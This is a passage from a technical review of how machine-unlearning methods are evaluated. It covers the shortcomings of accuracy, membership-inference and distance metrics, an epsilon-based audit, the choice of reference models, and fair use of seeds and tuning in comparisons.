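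| Far side, usual case | Near 100% | Succeeds at least as often as on the original | Higher than the original's | Larger than the original's |
| Far side, rarer case | No higher than the original's | No more successful than on the original | Lower than the original's | Larger than the original's |

An evaluator who prefers low accuracy on the forget set would rank the initial, untrained model first, and the efficacy score often would too. A membership inference attack can't separate this model from a retrained one, because an untrained network treats all images alike. Only the distance metric is lowest for the retrained model, but distance alone doesn't show whether the algorithm stopped too early, overshot or went the wrong way.

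The linear classifier with an original weight of 1.28 and a retrained weight of 1.33 illustrates the last row. Descent-ascent changed its weight to 0.85. All three weights classify every forgotten example correctly, so accuracy does not change. Forgotten and unseen examples on the same coordinate have the same loss, so an attack based on loss cannot distinguish them. Only the efficacy score changes, and it wrongly suggests an improvement.

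Metrics can be just as misleading on real networks. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, and one of them, L-CODEC, reduced a classifier's test accuracy to 10% when it removed a whole class. The damaged network classified none of the forgotten images correctly, the same result as a retrained network. Membership inference attacks based on three different properties of its outputs classified all the forgotten images as unseen. On the retrained network, one of these attacks classified only 62% of the forgotten images as unseen.

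### The case for one yardstick

If evaluators chose a metric based on the direction in which an algorithm moves a model's parameters, they couldn't rank algorithms that move them in different directions. A score of 0.8 for rewinding on one scale and 0.6 for Amnesiac Unlearning on another wouldn't help a model's owner choose between them. The evaluator would also have to know the direction before picking the metric, and the direction can vary with the forget set and the training history. Measuring it requires a retrained model, and an evaluator who has one can directly measure how far the unlearned model is from it.

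It makes more sense for the goal to determine the metric. *SMI* (2026) describes unlearning as a transport problem, in which an algorithm must move the distribution of original models onto the distribution of retrained models. Algorithms may do this in different ways, but the target distribution is the same for all of them. If the goal is to match retraining, an algorithm that ends near the initial model has done badly, and a poor score is fair.

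### An audit based on ε

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built a common yardstick from the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning. Their audit works as follows:

1. The auditor sets aside a pool of data and divides it into batches.
2. In each run, the auditor picks half of the batches at random, trains a model on them and the retain set, and has the algorithm unlearn them.
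3. From the final model's outputs, the auditor guesses which batches the model has unlearned and which it never saw.
4. After many runs, the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε that holds with 95% confidence.

The conversion relies on a simple argument. If every unlearned model is within ε of the same retrained model, two models that unlearned different batches are within 2ε of each other. When there are $M$ equally likely selections of batches, the chance of guessing the right one is therefore at most

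$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+M-1}.$$

If there are two batches and the model unlearned one of them, $M$ is 2. An auditor who is right 90% of the time over very many runs can conclude that $e^{2\varepsilon}$ is at least 9, so ε is at least 1.1.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and a small language model on Shakespeare's plays. The table gives their lower bounds for three methods that lack a valid guarantee for neural networks. In the "separate classes" column, the forget and retain sets came from mostly different classes.

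| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based (a Newton-style step plus noise) | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

If ε is 80, the definition allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about $5\times10^{34}$, so it gives no useful guarantee. This was hard to see from accuracy. When the forget set was random, the classifiers were about 59% accurate on the forgotten images and 54% on test images after fine-tuning or gradient ascent. The proof for the Hessian-based method covers only convex losses.

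By contrast, the bounds were very small for rewinding and model clipping. Model clipping limits the size of the weights and adds noise at each step before fine-tuning on the retain set. The audit therefore separated methods with a proof that applies to neural networks from methods without one.

But a low bound is much weaker evidence than a high one. The audit's lower bound for model clipping was about zero even when the settings guaranteed only an ε of 100,000, which is no protection. The audit may have missed what the model still contained. A related audit did somewhat better on two convex problems, where the mathematics is simpler, but its lower bounds were still only 0.29 and 1.45 for a guaranteed ε of 5.

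The size of the gap between the two groups is also partly due to the setup. For CIFAR-100 methods without a guarantee, the pool held 4,500 single images, and the auditor made guesses about 3,000 of them. For model clipping, the auditor used six batches of 750, which allow only 20 selections. Even if all the guesses had been right in all 100 runs, the bound would have been only about 3.2, the solution of

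$$\left(\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+19}\right)^{100} = 0.05.$$

Sarmasarkar and colleagues used large batches because auditors need them to beat random guessing on methods with a guarantee. The ceiling therefore doesn't explain the scores near zero, but comparing 0 with 80 exaggerates the difference.

The audit also takes a lot of computation. Each method without a guarantee took 60 runs of training and unlearning, and model clipping may have taken as many as 1,100. The bounds assume that δ is zero, but the guarantees for rewinding and model clipping allow a small positive δ, so the audit doesn't test exactly those guarantees.

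For Becker and Liebig's question, the audit's most important limitation is that it does not detect the failure of an algorithm that always returns the initial weights. Those weights hold no trace of which batches the algorithm had to forget, so the auditor can only guess. The audit's definition of unlearning, like Golatkar and colleagues', accepts this result. An evaluator must measure accuracy separately to see that such a model is useless.

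### The tug-of-war score

The tug-of-war score needs far fewer models. It combines three accuracy gaps between the unlearned model and a retrained one, and equals 1 when all three accuracies match. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) uses it alongside a second version, which replaces the accuracy gap on the forget set with the gap in how many forgotten images a membership inference attack classifies as unseen.

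The table gives both versions for two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, after a request to forget 3,000 images. SalUn trains on random labels for the forget set but changes only the weights that matter most for that set.

| Method | ViT-Small: accuracy version | ViT-Small: attack version | Swin-Small: accuracy version | Swin-Small: attack version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.891 | 0.831 | 0.886 | 0.832 |
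| Fine-tuning | 0.928 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.924 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.916 | 0.968 | 0.944 | 0.888 |
| SalUn | 0.956 | 0.766 | 0.950 | 0.568 |

SalUn scores best on both networks under the accuracy version of the metric, but worse than doing nothing under the attack version. This may be because SalUn overshoots, making forgotten images look more unseen than retraining would. When Li and colleagues used SalUn to forget part of a class, an attack based on the network's confidence classified 99% of the forgotten images as unseen, compared with 14% for a retrained network. SalUn's network still classified all of those images correctly.

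The original model's high score also makes it easy to overrate a method. On ViT-Small, the original model already scored 0.891 out of 1, so fine-tuning's score of 0.928 closed only about a third of the remaining gap. Because the score uses absolute gaps, it can't distinguish too much forgetting from too little. The score also requires a retrained model for every forget set and network, so researchers can use it to compare methods, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to avoid retraining.

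### Why several measurements are still necessary

Li and colleagues conclude that no single metric can capture effectiveness, efficiency and preserved accuracy. Their time and storage figures support this. L-CODEC took about eight times as long as retraining, and Amnesiac Unlearning needed 428 gigabytes of storage for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. No measure of forgetting would reveal either problem. But this is a reason to measure different *properties* of an algorithm, and it would hold even if every algorithm moved the weights in the same direction.

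Forgetting alone can also require several measurements, because a model can approach a retrained one in some respects and move away in others. Khan and colleagues compared the 170 models in their study that still worked with the original models they came from:

- By accuracy on the forget and retain sets, 132 of the 170 (78%) were closer to the retrained model than the original had been.
- By the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, 65 were closer.
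- By their internal activations, 11 were closer.

The activation result needs some care because Khan and colleagues used a single retrained model for each comparison, and because an update at a right angle to the direction of retraining also increases the distance. They acknowledge that activation distance grows with the size of the update. Still, the figures show that "distance from retraining" depends on which part of the model's behaviour an evaluator chooses to compare.

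Khan and colleagues also tested which common metrics track the gap in accuracies between unlearned and retrained models. They used rank correlation, where a positive value means that models with a lower metric tend to have a smaller gap. Over all 234 models, the correlation was 0.58 for activation distance, 0.36 for the difference in predicted probabilities, and −0.51 for forget-set accuracy. For membership inference it was −0.14, which was too weak to distinguish from zero. After they excluded collapsed models, the correlation rose to 0.47 for forget-set accuracy but fell to −0.07 for activation distance and −0.19 for the difference in predicted probabilities. These last two metrics had seemed the most reliable mainly because they separated collapsed models from working ones.

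Membership inference failed partly because the attack may do better than chance even on a retrained model. In one setting, it distinguished forgotten from unseen questions better on the retrained model (0.19, where 0 is chance) than on the original (0.01). If a lower score meant more forgetting, the original model would already have forgotten more than the retrained one.

Different attacks can also give different results on the same model. *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares the success rates of three attacks on unlearned and retrained networks. The attacks use a model's loss, its confidence in the right answer, and its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its predictions. When a random 10% of CIFAR-10 was removed, SalUn came within 0.3 percentage points of retraining under the loss attack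 but was 7.4 points off under the entropy attack. Bad Teacher was 2.5 points off under the entropy attack and 19.3 under the confidence attack.

Fisher Forgetting produced the largest disagreement between metrics. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove a class from a network with most of its weights pruned, the loss attack's result was within 1.6 points of the result for retraining. The confidence attack's result was 99 points away, and the network still recognised 99.7% of the forgotten images. The loss attack's gap was probably small because that attack relies on differences between forgotten and unseen images, and a network that still recognises the whole class responds similarly to both.

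Lee and colleagues argue that many methods are biased towards the property they change directly. Gradient ascent raises the loss, for instance, and Bad Teacher raises the entropy. This is the closest that later work comes to Becker and Liebig's idea that a metric suits some mechanisms better than others. But the practical advice is different, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works. Evaluators should therefore run every attack on every method and give most weight to the worst result. Matching each method with the attack that suits it would hide its weakness.

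Their evidence for a general pattern is weaker than these examples. They count a method as insufficient whenever it ranks in the bottom 30% under an attack, so some methods must fail even if all are good. They also use the comparison to promote their own method, WIG, which resets some weights and then fine-tunes on the retain set. On the random forget set, WIG's average gap was only slightly smaller than SalUn's (3.2 points versus 3.6).

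Which metric is best depends on how much an evaluator values different requirements. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 metrics for language models that also process images. It checked whether each metric could distinguish models that had learned the target information from models that had not, and whether its result held after relearning and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. A statistical comparison with a model trained only on the retain set did best on the first test but less well on the second. BLEU, which counts word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, had the best combined result.

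### Different goals require different reference models

A person who withdraws one photograph and a company that wants to remove dangerous know-how from a model are asking for different things. Triantafillou and colleagues call the first task "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the second. Let $S$ be the examples in a request, and let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the training examples of the same concept or behaviour. The reference models are then

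$$A(D \setminus S) \quad\text{for removing examples,} \qquad A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}) \quad\text{for removing the concept.}$$

Becker and Liebig's data show how much this can matter. Suppose a request names 25 of the 100 training images of one digit. A network retrained without those 25 images classified 96% of them correctly, while a network retrained without any images of the digit got none right. Amnesiac Unlearning also got none of the 25 right. On this measure it failed badly at removing the examples but matched the reference for removing the digit altogether. (It also ruined the rest of the network, so it would be a poor choice for either purpose.)

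When the forget set contains every example of a concept, the two reference models are identical, so experiments that remove whole classes, including many on internal representations, can't show which goal an algorithm serves better. The two goals differ most for examples that the model has hardly memorised. Removing only their influence requires almost no change to the model, whereas removing the concept they belong to may require a large one.

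The right test depends on the reference model. A membership inference attack on the forget set suits the removal of examples but not the removal of a concept, because the attack could fail on every example in the request while the model retained the concept from others. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that if an attack could identify other training examples of the concept, this would show that the concept remained. They also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms designed to remove known examples failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

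The second reference model requires a list of every example of a concept, which is rarely available for a large language model. For a general ability such as detecting edges in images, there may be no sensible list. Without a list, an evaluator has to test the model's behaviour, which doesn't measure how far the model is from a retrained one.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that "unlearning" should refer only to methods that aim to make a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal "untraining". The two groups use "unlearning" in opposite ways, but both want researchers to name the goal before choosing a metric. Yoon and colleagues ask for a comparison with a retrained model or a clearly stated substitute. In their example, a model has learned general mathematics from a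 set of exercises. If its owner only suppresses its answers to those exercises, it can still solve new problems, but a model retrained without the exercises could not.

### What direction can still add

Once the goal is fixed, an evaluator can rank an algorithm without knowing its direction. Direction is more useful for diagnosing a poor result. For example, a developer can run the algorithm for longer if the prediction margins behind a poor KLoM score show that the model has forgotten too little, or for less time if it has forgotten too much.

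Becker and Liebig's proposal also has a narrower use. A developer adjusting a single method often has no retrained model, and a score that takes little compute and works for that method could help them choose between settings. The efficacy score might do this for algorithms that try to approximate a retrained model, if the developer also checks accuracy. It wouldn't support a claim that the method is better than one of a different kind.

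### Making comparisons fair

Even a good metric can produce an unfair ranking if the experiment favours one method. Many studies start every algorithm from a single original model and repeat only the unlearning step with different random seeds. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, compared this design with one that used eleven original models, each trained with its own seed. The two designs' results differed most for SSD and a variant of it. These methods contain no randomness, so they always give the same result from the same original model, but their results varied widely between original models.

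If $Z$ is the value of a metric and $S$ the seed used for the original training, the total variance is

$$\operatorname{var}(Z) = \operatorname{var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid S]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{var}(Z \mid S)\big].$$

The first term is the variation between original models, and the second is the variation between unlearning runs from the same original. For an algorithm without randomness, the second term is zero, so repeating the unlearning step on the same original adds no information. Gradient ascent in the toy model, for example, always gives the same result from the same original weight, but its result changes with the order of training. Lanyon and colleagues compared only one instance of each design, so their study illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how many seeds are enough.

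Tuning can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In Khan and colleagues' study, the method that came closest to the retrained model's accuracies changed with the learning rate. On one set of questions, fine-tuning was closest at the highest rate, a form of descent-ascent at the middle rate and SalUn at the lowest. The rankings at the highest and lowest rates had a correlation of −0.60. A comparison at a single learning rate would therefore have mostly shown which method suited that rate.

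*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tuned 18 methods equally, with three searches of 100 settings per method, each from a different original model, and evaluated them on ten sets of initial weights. Two entries from the NeurIPS competition, MSG and CT, were consistently among the best. The same two methods did badly in *MUBox*, which used the settings from each method's original source. When they removed 1,000 random images, test accuracy fell to 84% and 66%, compared with 93% after retraining. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on settings chosen for another network.

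A method tuned on one metric is likely to do well on that metric, so researchers should tune all methods for the same objective, then evaluate them with other metrics and on forget sets not used for tuning.

Forgetting is hard to compare across models unless they are about equally useful. When Lee and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-10, the average gap from retraining on the three attacks and forget-set accuracy was 3.0 points for SSD and 3.9 for SalUn. But SSD's networks classified only 78% of the retain set correctly, while SalUn's classified all of it correctly. Evaluators can avoid this problem by setting a limit in advance, such as retain and test accuracy within two points of a retrained model's, and comparing each method's best result within that limit. If no setting of a method meets the limit, they should report that as a failure. They should also include the original model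 in the comparison, since some methods score worse than it does.
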